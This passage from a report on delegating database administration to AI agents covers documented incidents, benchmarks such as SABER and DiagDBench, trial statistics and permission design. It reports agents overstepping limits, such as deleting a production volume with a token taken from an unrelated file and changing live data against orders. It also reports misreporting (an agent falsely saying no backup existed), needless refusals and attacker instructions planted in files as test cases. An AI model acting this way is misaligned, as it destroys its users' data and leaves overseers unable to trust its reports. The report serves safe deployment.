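|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked belief | Lemkin assumed that preview and production had separate databases | Grigorev assumed that the command would remove only duplicates | Crane assumed that the token could only manage domains; the agent apparently assumed that the deletion would affect only staging |
| Authority wider than the task | A development agent could change live data | An agent cleaning up duplicates could delete the whole course platform | A token meant for domains could delete storage |
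| Irreversible command | No: rollback worked | Yes, for the customer | Yes, for the customer |
| No copy out of reach | No: earlier versions survived | No: AWS had a hidden snapshot | No: Railway had backups at another site |

The best-documented beliefs in the accounts are the founders' own. An organisation that tests only its agent's assumptions would miss Crane's belief about the token and Lemkin's about the database. Grigorev teaches Terraform in his courses, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, so inexperience was not the only problem.

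The role of excessive permissions is least obvious in the DataTalks.Club incident, because an agent asked to delete duplicates needs permission to delete something. Its permissions were too broad because the new site and the course platform shared one setup. If the two had been separate, as the agent had advised, it could have deleted everything in the new setup without affecting the courses.

A copy of the data survived in all three cases, so the fourth link, taken literally, is absent from each, and none is an established example of permanent loss. The founders lacked a recent copy that they knew about and could restore themselves. Lemkin had a recent copy he could restore, but the agent told him it didn't exist. Grigorev and Crane depended on copies that they could not see and that their suppliers had to find. For some hours, Grigorev believed that his older courses might be gone for good.

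The chain is more useful for finding places to intervene than for predicting accidents. If PocketOS's token had covered only domains, the agent's wrong guess would have ended in an error message. If Grigorev had kept a recent copy in a separate account, he could have started restoring it that night. Many organisations probably have agents with too much access and poor backups but haven't lost anything yet. We know about these three cases because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often the same conditions do no harm.

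### Who was to blame

Crane blames the PocketOS deletion on Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. Grigorev writes of his own case, "This incident was my fault", while others blame the model.

The argument for blaming the model is that having access did not excuse its actions. A contractor who was asked to repair a staging system but used a key from an unrelated file to delete a disk would be at fault, even if no safeguard had stopped them. Lemkin's orders to change nothing were very clear. The PocketOS instructions were less clear than Crane suggests, because the rule that the agent quoted back to him prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and does not mention storage. Even without a written rule, though, an agent should ask before making a deletion that nobody requested. It is harder to say what a customer can do about this. Crane was already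 using what he considered the best model on sale, so waiting for a better one would have left him exposed to the same risk.

Cursor, the tool maker, handles both the user's request and the agent's command, so it could have compared them and stopped a deletion that nobody had requested. Railway, the hosting company, received only a valid token and an instruction. Crane quotes Cursor's advertising of "Destructive Guardrails" for production systems, and says a Cursor team member admitted in December 2025 that its planning mode had a critical bug. In Cursor's defence, the agent's command identified the volume only by a code, which did not show that the volume held production data. But the command did name the operation as a deletion, which was reason enough to ask the user first. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

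Crane says Railway's failures were arguably worse, because they affected every customer with production data on its platform. A provider can refuse or delay a command even when the model, the tool and the user have all failed. Railway already gave people who clicked "delete" in its dashboard two days to change their minds, so it evidently knew that immediate deletion was dangerous. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues more generally that such cases are failures of tools rather than agents, though he writes on the blog of a company that sells database tools. Railway responds that its interface did what an authenticated caller asked, as customers' automated scripts require. Abdelwahab adds that the agent bypassed the connection Railway designed for agents, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens.

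The remaining party is the customer, who knows which data the business must not lose, decides where to keep its passwords, and can store a copy with another company. PocketOS left a token with full rights in a file, and its own fallback copy was three months old. When sungkhum asked Railway about the incident in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, another user replied that anyone who didn't leave a production key "in a random file" should be fine. Tom's Hardware likewise presents the DataTalks.Club case as one of improper supervision, and Grigorev largely agrees, since he had ignored the agent's advice, let it run the destructive command and never fully tested his backups. But customers can guard only against dangers they know about. Lemkin, who was building without a developer, had no obvious reason to suspect that a preview would use the live database.

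Press reports in 2026 linked an interruption at AWS to Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, but Amazon blamed user error. They may both be right, since an employee could have mistakenly given the tool more access than its task required, and the tool could then have issued the command that caused the interruption.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because each party controlled a different step leading to the loss, and several of them could have prevented it. Anyone delegating database work to an AI should concentrate on the steps they control, because a company's customers suffer the outage even if its supplier should have refused the command.

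### Thin reports and the missing failure rate

Two later reports are thinly sourced. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 reportedly mistook a production database for a test database. In October 2026, a report described the deletion of a television edit. Drawing lessons from either would require a first-hand account of the command, the permissions that allowed it and what was recovered. The same caution applies to Madden's passing mention of an agent that dropped 87 tables in response to a schema warning.

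Nobody can calculate a failure rate from public incidents, because people rarely report the tasks that agents complete without a problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten deletions of production data became public in a year. The known failure rate would be one in 10,000 if agents had carried out 100,000 comparable tasks, but one in ten million if they had carried out 100 million. Ten would also be an undercount, since a company that restores its data from a backup has little reason to tell anyone. An organisation that wants to know how often its own agent fails will have to measure the failure rate on its own tasks.

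## Testing whether an agent can do the work

Researchers and software companies have built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method, to test database agents. A benchmark can't show how often an agent would fail in a particular organisation, but it can show which kinds of work agents still get wrong, and some of the methods are worth copying in a local trial. The scores need careful reading, since the best models scored about 25% on one recent test of diagnosis and 100% on another.

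### Answering questions from several databases

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes the Data Agent Benchmark, which contains 104 questions about 17 datasets. The researchers interviewed six companies building agents to answer business questions, then reproduced the difficulties those companies reported. Every question requires data from more than one database. In 73% of the questions, identifiers for the same item differ between databases, so a book might be bid_123 in one and bref_123 in another. In 84%, the agent has to extract facts such as dates from ordinary sentences.

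Three agents attempted each question five times, and a program checked their answers. With each collection weighted equally, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right 57% of the time, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%. These scores, called pass@1, estimate the chance that a single attempt succeeds. No agent scored above 70% even when one correct answer in five attempts was enough. That looser standard wouldn't help a manager at the furniture company, because she wouldn't know which of the five answers to believe.

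The agents usually found the right tables. A language model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 57% to faulty execution of a sound plan, 31% to a plan that could not have worked and 11% to the wrong data. A human reviewer agreed exactly with 20 of the 30 labels checked, so the order of the causes is more reliable than the percentages. In one case, an agent searched medical records for the word MALE and also matched every record containing FEMALE. Like the revenue query that counted cancelled orders, such a query runs without raising an error.

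An agent may well do better than 57% on one tidy database, because Ma and colleagues deliberately damaged the test data, for example by swapping zeros and letter Os in contract numbers. But the scoring is lenient, because the checking program accepts a response that contains the right answer even if it also contains wrong ones. All 104 questions only require reading data, so the benchmark gives no evidence about agents that change it.

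### Finding the cause of a failure

*ORCA-Bench* (Gong, Choi and colleagues) tested five models on 1,079 diagnostic tasks. Traversal, a company that sells an AI tool for investigating outages, built the benchmark with Columbia University and Cornell Tech. They ran an online shop made up of 19 services for six days, and gave the agents its source code and more than 50 GB of measurements and logs. At medium difficulty, the best model identified every root cause in 25.3% of incidents. When the agents started from a vague report such as "users are reporting site issues", the best model did so in 10%.

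Edge Delta's *RCA Bench* (2026) gives almost the opposite impression. Edge Delta, which also sells AI agents for investigating failures, ran 34 models three times on each of 36 incidents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each passed all 108 of its runs.

The form of the answer probably explains much of the gap. In Edge Delta's test, the model receives a list of recent code changes and must pick the one that caused the incident, or answer "none". The list can be long (one incident has 307 code changes and about 24 MB of data) and misleading, because Edge Delta plants harmless changes close to when the trouble starts. In ORCA-Bench, the agent gets no such list and must find every fault, even when several overlap.

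The agents also start with different information. Edge Delta supplies an alert and a fixed window of data from around the incident. An agent in ORCA-Bench has to search the shop's monitoring tools, sometimes for a fault that began many hours before anyone noticed it.

Newer models may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Traversal's summary describes the five models only as frontier models, so their age is unclear. But even the older GPT-5.4 passed 83% of its runs on Edge Delta's test, far more than 25%.

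A second test from the same company, Edge Delta's *Blast Radius Bench* (2026), shows how much the task matters. The model must name the service that failed first and trace how the failure spread to others. GPT-6 Astra passed only 65% of the runs. Edge Delta reduced the data for each incident to a few kilobytes, which the model could read in full, so the volume of data cannot explain the lower score. A common mistake was to blame a service that was only affected by a failure elsewhere.

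Both companies have something to gain from their results. Traversal sells specialised infrastructure and argues that a good model is not enough without it. A perfect score makes agents like Edge Delta's look ready for work, though the company also published the 65% result. A buyer can still compare the test designs with her own incidents. Edge Delta's first test is the closer match if her engineers usually know that a recent release caused the trouble and need to find the faulty change, while ORCA-Bench is closer if their incidents begin with a customer complaining that the site is slow.

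### Repairing a live database

An agent that repairs a database has to find the cause, remove it and avoid damaging anything else. In *DBA-Bench*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured these separately in 106 scenarios on PostgreSQL databases running active workloads. They tested eight automated systems in 848 runs, which works out to one run per system per scenario. They restored a snapshot before each run so that changes made in one run could not affect the next.

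The systems diagnosed the fault in 32.7% of runs, achieved the required outcome in 19.6%, and did so safely in 12.4%. If every safe pass also counts as a successful outcome, more than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety condition. A team that checked only whether the database had recovered would have accepted those unsafe repairs.

The best automated system passed safely in 17.9% of the scenarios (about 19), compared with 93.4% (about 99) for the human reference. The human result shows that most of the tasks were possible. Zhao and colleagues, whose own benchmark is discussed next, count 241 DBA-Bench cases on two database systems, so a larger version may exist with different results.

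Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DIAGDBENCH*, tested eight agents on 454 faults in PostgreSQL and MySQL. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 56.24 out of 100, when it ran in a simple loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result. This is not a success rate. The researchers calculate the score for each case as follows:

score = 0.70 × repair + 0.30 × report

The repair score is zero if the database's normal work still fails, if it takes at least eight times as long as before the fault, or if the agent changed the meaning of a query by rewriting it. An agent that restores exactly the normal speed gets 80 points for repair and can earn more only by exceeding that speed. With a perfect report, its total would be 0.70 × 80 + 0.30 × 100 = 86, so an agent could repair every fault and still score well below 100.

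Safety makes up only a tenth of the report part of this score, or 3 points out of 100. In one case, long-running work by other users had blocked the database, and GPT-6 Astra kept ending their sessions while new ones took their place. A human administrator who commented on the case objected that ending active sessions could disrupt work in progress. The administrator would have traced the repeated updates to their source and coordinated with the people responsible. Anyone choosing an agent by its total score would learn little about whether it behaves this way.

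The faults are also harder than average. Zhao and colleagues ran an agent based on o3, an older OpenAI model, on thousands of candidate cases and kept the 600 in which the agent left the database in the worst state. After an expert reviewed these, 454 remained. A team whose agent mostly handles routine faults may see better results.

In 56.2% of GPT-6 Astra's error cases, the queries ran correctly but took more than 20% longer than before the fault. An engineer who closes the ticket as soon as the error messages stop would miss the slowdown.

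DBAIOps, the diagnostic system with 20 reported deployments, scored only 23.27 on the PostgreSQL cases and 11.03 on the MySQL ones, although it also used GPT-6 Astra. Its developers designed it to write reports, so the researchers had a language model turn each report into a repair script. DBAIOps could not see whether the repair worked and try again. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against its diagnoses, but they are a good reason to check any script derived from a report before running it.

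### Safe conduct without an attacker

In both the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents, an agent doing legitimate work chose a destructive command. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models for this kind of behaviour in 716 tasks. Each task places an agent in an isolated software project with files, settings and sometimes a database. *SABER* records the agent's commands and the resulting changes, and counts a violation if the agent runs or recommends an action listed as harmful for that task, or leaves the project in a harmful state.

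| Scenario | Tasks | What the agent encounters | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded injection | 289 | An attacker's instructions hidden in a file or in a tool's output | 70.1% |
| Risky self-selection | 186 | A reasonable request that it can fulfil safely or dangerously | 68.3% |
| Contextual warnings | 241 | A reasonable request that information in the project shows to be unsafe | 82.5% |

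The rates are for all 13 models together and leave out runs in which the agent failed to do the task or refused needlessly.

The results were almost the same without an attacker. In a typical risky self-selection task, an agent might reset an entire database when a small migration would have been enough, or free disk space by deleting files that others share. A filter that detects malicious instructions can't prevent these errors, because there are no such instructions. Refusing would also be wrong, because the developer's request is reasonable. The agent has to find a less destructive way to carry it out, and ask the developer if it can't find one.

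Agents had the most trouble with contextual warnings. Suppose the developer at the furniture company asks her agent to reset shop_staging, but a comment in a settings file says the accounts department is using that database for a report until Friday. Her request doesn't mention this, so the agent must find the comment, recognise that it applies to the reset, and tell her before doing anything. An agent may also read a warning and carry on, so staff who rely on a note in a file to protect a database should expect some agents to ignore it.

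Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 31.0% of the tasks safely. Its other reported rates imply that, out of every 100 tasks, it rightly refused about 8, failed or needlessly refused 14 or 15, and committed a violation in about 47. Hu and colleagues report a violation rate of 54.7% because they exclude the failures and needless refusals from the total.

This model had done very well on tests of whether it would refuse harmful requests, complying with only 0.6% of those in one widely used set. GPT-5.4 complied with none, yet its violation rate in SABER was 63.9%. A supplier's refusal figures are therefore poor evidence that its model will choose safe commands when the request is harmless.

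The violation rates are much higher than a team should expect in ordinary work, because the researchers built a trap into every task. Their scoring may also raise the rates, since a language model can add violations to those that fixed rules detect but can't remove any. The isolated projects don't fully reproduce a real company's permission systems, which might block some of the harmful commands. The tests measure what an agent attempts, which helps a team decide what its permissions need to block.

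### Newer versions of the tested models

Several of these results describe models that already have successors. SABER tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, while Edge Delta's lists from October 2026 include the later GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5. Many of SABER's open models, including GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, also have newer versions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both in the Data Agent Benchmark, are no longer their makers' strongest models, and two of the systems in DBA-Bench ran on GPT-5.5. DiagDBench and Edge Delta's tests include GPT-6 Astra.

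Even a recently published evaluation may test old models. *Evaluating LLMs in Database Scenarios* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models on tasks from database design to maintenance, but the strongest was GPT-4o, which is several generations old. The paper's scores are therefore of little use to someone choosing an agent now.

Newer models probably answer more questions correctly and diagnose more faults, but it is harder to predict whether they also behave more safely. In SABER, DeepSeek-V3.2 failed or refused needlessly in 13.8% of tasks, compared with 26.1% for the older DeepSeek-V3, but its violation rate was higher, at 79.6% compared with 72.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a more capable model gets further into a task and so has more opportunities to do harm. A team using Claude Opus 5.5 can't assume that Opus 4.6's violation rate still applies, or that the problem has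 gone away.

### Running a local trial

An organisation can test an agent on its own past tickets, the requests and fault reports that its staff have already dealt with. They reflect its actual databases and habits, and somebody knows how each one ended. A trial could follow these steps:

1. The team draws tickets at random from the kind of work it wants to delegate. It removes the notes on how staff resolved them, so the agent cannot simply look up the answer. Ma and colleagues blocked network access for a similar reason.
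2. For each ticket, an administrator writes down the correct final state before the agent runs. For the test-data ticket, the 300 test orders should be gone and the other 40,000 unchanged.
3. The team builds a copy of the database as it stood before the ticket and replaces customers' personal details. It puts the copy under an account that cannot reach production, and removes live passwords from every file the agent can read. PocketOS's agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task.
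4. The team adds cases in which the agent should change nothing.
5. The agent works with the same model, instructions, tools and type of permissions that it would have in production, while a program generates a realistic load. The team restores the copy before every run.
6. A program compares the final state with the one the administrator wrote down. Someone also checks the agent's commands and its written answer.
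7. An administrator who hasn't seen the tickets before works through a sample of them under the same conditions. If she can't solve a ticket either, the fault may lie in the test.

The cases in step 4 are easy to forget, because companies rarely open a ticket for something that needed no action. The team can write some itself. A database might be slow because of a sale that will end in an hour, or a colleague may already have made the requested change. A request to clear test data might point to a production database, in which case the agent should stop and ask. ORCA-Bench includes tasks without any fault, and eight of the incidents in Edge Delta's first test have no cause in the code. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, got only 29% right in the test's main group of such incidents and blamed a harmless change in most of the others. An agent that does this might undo a good change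 during an unrelated outage.

If all the cases called for inaction, an agent that refused everything would get full marks. The team should mix these cases with ordinary tickets and count a needless refusal as a failure, as Hu and colleagues do. It should still record refusals separately from damage, because emptying a table once may take the company a weekend to repair, which is worse than the time wasted by refusing 20 tickets.

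Scoring the final state catches errors the agent's report leaves out. In the test-data ticket, a report of "300 orders deleted" may be true even though the agent gave itself wider permissions to delete them. The program should compare every table, along with the database's structure, accounts and settings, because unwanted changes may be outside the part the ticket mentions. It should also check that the backups still exist.

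In *Executable Ground Truth*, Dhatri C and Yashwanth tested repairs to faulty programs by running the repaired code. Three of their six models fixed all five incidents. The other three fixed only one each, mainly because they never finished. An evaluator who graded only written reports would miss this. Five incidents are too few to establish a failure rate, but the method applies equally well to a database.

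The agent's written answer still needs its own score, because the final state can look correct even if the agent has named the wrong cause.

### How much a clean trial proves

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent runs without damaging anything. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times, or (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a result is:

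p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

This is the 95% upper bound, and it is just below 1%. An agent that performs 200 runs a day could therefore do damage about twice a day and still be consistent with the trial. It may be far safer than that, but the trial is too small to show it. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a quick estimate of the bound. The team would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower the bound to 0.1%, or about one failure every five days. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

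The calculation works only if the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one run does not help predict the result of another. Running 30 tickets ten times each produces 300 results, but they are not independent, because an agent that mishandles a ticket once is likely to mishandle it again. In Edge Delta's Blast Radius Bench, GPT-6 Astra got the same result in all three attempts at each of the 17 scenarios, failing six and passing eleven, so the repeats added almost nothing to what the first attempt had shown.

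If every repeat gave the same result as the first run, 30 clean tickets would provide only 30 independent results. The upper bound would then be 9.5%, or 19 damaging runs a day at the same workload. The real bound lies between 1% and 9.5%, depending on how often the repeats differ, and a cautious team will use 9.5%.

The same correction applies to the perfect score in Edge Delta's first test. If its 108 runs were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.7%, but the test contains only 36 incidents, so the bound is about 8%. Edge Delta reports a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus zero beside the score. An interval based on the variation between results has no width when every result is the same, so a width of zero doesn't show that the failure rate is zero.

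Running the same ticket several times can reveal that an agent handles it correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. A team that runs each ticket only once may count such a ticket as safe. After a few repeats, though, new tickets usually add more information than further runs. The new tickets should differ in substance, since a team learns little more from 50 requests to add the same kind of index than from five.

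Even a well-designed trial covers only the kind of work, model and permissions that the team tested. Many organisations also won't have 300 suitable tickets. With 60 different tickets and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.9%, or nearly ten damaging runs a day at 200 runs a day. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the work before it takes effect, but it is a poor basis for letting an agent delete production data unsupervised.

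## Deciding how much authority each task gets

A trial estimates how often an agent goes wrong, but the agent's authority should also depend on how much damage its mistakes would do. A team therefore has to rate the operations as well as the agent. An error rate of one in 50 may be acceptable for adding indexes, while even one in 10,000 may be too high for dropping tables.

### Rating the operations

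One task can trigger many operations. An agent clearing test data needs to read rows and delete some of them, but its account and tools may also let it empty a table, change permissions or delete a storage volume. The team should list everything the agent's accounts and passwords allow, since PocketOS's agent deleted a volume during a task that didn't require it. The list should also include starting other agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts the right to pass authority on to other agents at the top of its scale, above acting alone.

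Most operations on such a list will be harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A Claude model classified the calls, and almost half came from software engineering, so the share for database work may differ. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls a day would take eight irreversible actions, and the team should spend most of its time on those.

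For each operation, the team answers four questions:

1. How long would it take to undo, and what would stay lost?
2. How many systems and people would a mistake affect?
3. How soon would somebody notice?
4. Can anything other than the agent check it, such as a measurement, a database rule or a person who understands the command?

People easily overestimate how reversible an action is. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), reversibility depends on the action and how hard it is to roll back in practice, regardless of who authorises it, so a manager's approval doesn't make a dropped table easier to restore. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers obligations elsewhere, such as a sale. If an agent wrongly marks 200 orders as paid and the warehouse ships them, correcting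 the rows won't bring the goods back.

The ratings below are for an invented company that has a standby database and daily backups but has never tested a restore.

| Operation | Undoing it | Who a mistake affects | When an error shows | Independent check | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read performance figures from a replica (a read-only copy) | Nothing to undo | Users of the replica | Within minutes | Read-only account | Acts unobserved |
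| Add an index | Minutes; nothing lost | Users of one table | Usually within three days | Automatic measurement before and after | Acts and reports |
| Add a server | Minutes; a small bill | Usually nobody | On the next bill | Cap on the number of servers | Acts and reports |
| Change a memory setting | Minutes, perhaps with a restart | Everyone using that database | At the next busy period | Load measurements, but only afterwards | Acts after approval |
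| Update customer rows | Hours, if someone saved the old values | Those customers | Perhaps after weeks | A person can check the condition and row count | Acts after approval |
| Switch to a standby | The latest orders may stay lost | All customers | Minutes, or later for missing orders | Measured delay of the standby | Acts after approval |
| Drop a table | Unknown without a tested restore | Every program that reads it | Minutes to a year | Search for programs that use it | System advises |
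| Delete a backup | Impossible | Everyone, after the next failure | When somebody needs the backup | None | System advises |

A good answer to one question shouldn't offset a bad answer to another. An agent may act unobserved only when it changes nothing. It may act and then report if other software measures or limits the effect and reverting the change restores everything that matters. It may act with a person's approval if any permanent loss is small and known beforehand, or if the person can spot mistakes in the proposal. For all other operations, the agent should only advise, and its account should have no permission to perform them. This restriction adds little work for an operation such as dropping a table, because companies rarely do it and a person can type the command.

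IMDA describes a similar approach at Dayos, which sells automation software. The company scored every type of internal IT request by how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions. IMDA gives no error rates. Dayos's rating of access requests as fully reversible seems generous, because someone wrongly given access to a folder may read its contents before the access is withdrawn.

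The agent shouldn't rate the tasks itself. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, asked ten models whether an agent should take a proposed action or check with the user, then had them carry out some of the same tasks with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when it was acting, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Models chose to go ahead less often when an action was irreversible, but the drop ranged from 17 to 63 percentage points. The scenarios involved files, calendars and purchases more than databases. Three of the models followed explicit written rules with at least 97.3% accuracy, so putting the ratings in the agent's instructions is worthwhile. The agent can still make mistakes in following them, and permissions have to guard against those.

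### Putting a price on mistakes

The ratings show which operations are dangerous, but they don't show whether delegating one is worth it. For that, the team can compare the labour saved with an estimate of the damage:

expected monthly loss = runs × chance of a harmful action × share not stopped × cost after recovery

The share not stopped is the fraction of harmful actions that get past every permission, check and reviewer. The cost after recovery includes staff time, lost sales and any unrecoverable data. In the following invented cases, nothing stops a harmful action, so the share is 1.

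An agent makes 1,000 index changes a month. It gets 2% of them wrong, and each mistake costs $50 to fix. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × $50 = $1,000, while the company saves $25,000 of labour, so delegation is clearly worthwhile.

The same company considers letting an agent make 20 schema changes a month, each with a 0.5% chance of harm. If a harmful change costs $2 million, the expected monthly loss is 20 × 0.005 × $2 million = $200,000, against $4,000 of labour saved. If a tested restore reduces the cost of a mistake to $40,000, the expected loss drops to $4,000, equal to the saving. The agent makes mistakes a quarter as often here as it did with indexes, but even with the restore, the company gains nothing by letting it act alone.

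Review could tip the balance. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for checking fields that software has read from documents, and the rule carries over to database commands. Review has the lower expected loss when:

chance of harm without review > chance of harm after review + (cost of a review ÷ cost of a harmful action)

Suppose reviewing a schema change costs $50 and catches four in five harmful changes, reducing the chance of harm from 0.5% to 0.1%. With the tested restore, the right-hand side is 0.1% + 0.125% = 0.225%, which is less than 0.5%, so review saves money. Reviews would cost $1,000 a month and the remaining mistakes $800, leaving $2,200 of the labour saving. Reviewing the index changes could never save money, however often the agent was wrong, because a review would cost $50 and so would a mistake.

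Without the restore, the same review would still leave a monthly cost of $41,000. A company in this position should test a restore before it hires reviewers.

### How far to trust the estimate

The least certain number is usually the chance of harm. *CASEL* (2026), which also multiplies probability by consequence to decide how an agent's next step should proceed, notes that nobody observes the true values, so any rule has to use estimates. The team should therefore repeat the calculation with the highest chance of harm that is consistent with its trial results.

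This comes nowhere near changing the decision about indexes. If about 11% of the changes were harmful, the share that Microsoft's service had to revert, the loss would be $5,500. It would reach $25,000 only if half of the changes were harmful.

The decision about schema changes no longer holds if the failure rate is 4.9%, the upper bound after 60 tickets without a failure. At that rate, the expected loss is $39,200 even with the tested restore. The team would need about 600 independent runs without a failure to lower the bound to 0.5%. At 20 changes a month, that would take two and a half years in production, so the evidence would have to come from trials on copies.

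Two agents with the same average loss can also pose very different risks. The agent with a tested restore has an expected loss of $4,000 a month. So does a much more accurate agent without one, which has a 0.01% chance of harm per change, with each harmful change costing $2 million. Over a year of 240 changes, the first agent has about a 70% chance of causing at least one $40,000 loss, while the second has a 2.4% chance of causing a $2 million loss. A company with $500,000 in the bank can pay for several of the smaller losses, but the larger one would bankrupt it.

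*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as a hard constraint and leaves it out of the overall reliability score. If safety were averaged in, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still score well.

A hard limit should override the expected loss in these cases:

- A single mistake could cost more than the organisation can survive, or could injure someone.
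- The operation could destroy the means of recovery, such as backups. The calculation for every other operation assumes that those backups exist.
- Nobody can say what the worst outcome would be.

The agent should have no permission to perform such an operation. A team can lift this limit by reducing the damage a mistake would do, for example by showing that a restore works within a day. A long run of successes isn't enough to lift it, because the second agent above would probably go years without a mistake.

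### Delay, human error and speed

The expected loss leaves out the cost of waiting for a person. Suppose an outage costs $500 a minute and the on-call engineer needs 20 minutes to log in, so the wait costs $10,000. If an agent restarts the failed server within a minute, the outage costs at most $500. If one restart in 20 prolonged the outage by an hour, that would add $1,500 on average. The agent is the better choice here, even though a 5% error rate would be too high for schema changes.

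People also delete production data, as a GitLab engineer did in 2017, so the AI's risk should be compared with that of the staff who would otherwise do the work. If they also cause harm in 0.5% of schema changes, the company already faces an expected loss of $200,000 a month because it has no way to restore the data, and delegation does not add to that loss.

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than users currently give them. When its own staff used Claude Code, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But a success rate doesn't measure how bad the failures were. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

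An agent's speed is a disadvantage when it makes a mistake. IMDA warns that agents may act too fast for oversight to stop an unauthorised action before it does harm. An engineer who changes 40 customers' databases by hand may notice a mistake on the second one. An agent could finish all 40 before anyone reads the first alert, turning a $40,000 mistake into a $1.6 million one. Expected loss is calculated separately for each change, so it may be no higher for the agent, even though the agent's losses would come all at once.

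Errors can also feed on each other, when an agent builds on an earlier result that nobody reviewed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the best share of actions to leave unreviewed:

a* = (c − h) ÷ (2βh)

Here c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. With c at $6, h at $2 and β at 1.5, it is best to leave two-thirds of actions unreviewed and have people review the rest. If errors didn't spread, reviewing nothing would be cheapest. Few teams could measure β, but the formula shows why full autonomy can be a mistake even when reviewing an action costs more than the expected harm from that action alone.

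The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, takes the most cautious position. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put reversibility before efficiency. Taken literally, this rules out letting an agent update customer rows, even with approval. But the guidance also calls for human approval before an agent deletes critical records, so some organisations are evidently expected to go beyond low-risk tasks.

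### Widening and withdrawing authority

Users tend to give an agent more authority as they get used to it. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still watching it. But a deletion that takes nine seconds can finish before a user interrupts it.

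Under the scheme in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent gains authority for one skill at a time, and only with evidence of competence and a recorded human decision. It loses authority automatically when quality drops. Making authority harder to gain than to lose suits database work, where a week of unnecessary approvals does far less harm than a week of bad changes.

Evidence for giving an agent more authority should be measured in runs rather than time. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a team that reconsiders an agent's autonomy after a quarter of routine updates without an incident. But a quarter might contain 2,000 updates or 12, and 12 clean runs would be consistent with a failure rate above 20%. Better protection, such as a newly tested restore or an automatic revert, is also a reason to widen authority. The team can widen access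 before it raises the agent's level of autonomy. GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools.

An operation should immediately drop at least one level of authority, until someone has found the cause, after a harmful action, a near miss that only luck kept from causing harm, a failed restore test, or the loss of an independent check. If the engineer who understood the billing tables leaves, a larger share of the agent's mistakes will get through, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

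The agent needs a new trial whenever its model version, tools, permissions or type of database changes. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found only small gains in overall reliability, so a newer model isn't reliably safer to leave unsupervised. Until the trial is complete, the agent should go back to giving advice or seeking approval for anything that changes data. Teams that rent a model should fix its version where the supplier allows it, so that they choose when to upgrade.

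IMDA suggests a full review for model updates and changes in autonomy, but a lighter one for prompt refinements. The lighter review may be too lax. Pochampally gave models the same decisions in five equivalent formats, and the share of cases in which a model chose to act shifted by up to 52.5 percentage points, though by only 4.2 for the steadiest model. After rewording an instruction, operators should at least rerun the trial cases in which the agent ought to stop and ask.

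## Restricting what the agent can reach

Once a team has chosen an agent's level of authority, it has to enforce that level through the agent's accounts. Nothing in the furniture company's live database would have blocked the agent's deletion, but several restrictions could have prevented it. The first step is to give the agent its own account, because if it logs in as somebody else, any limit on the agent also limits that person.

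### A separate account

If the agent logs in as the developer, it has all her rights. If it has its own account, an administrator can give it fewer rights and lock it out during an incident while the developer keeps working. The database's logs also then show which commands came from the agent.

A new account alone does not restrict the agent. If the administrator copies the developer's rights to it, the agent can do everything it could before. The agent may also keep using the developer's account, because a program started from her command window normally receives the settings stored there, including any password. The team therefore has to run the agent somewhere that holds none of her settings, files or saved passwords, such as a separate machine.

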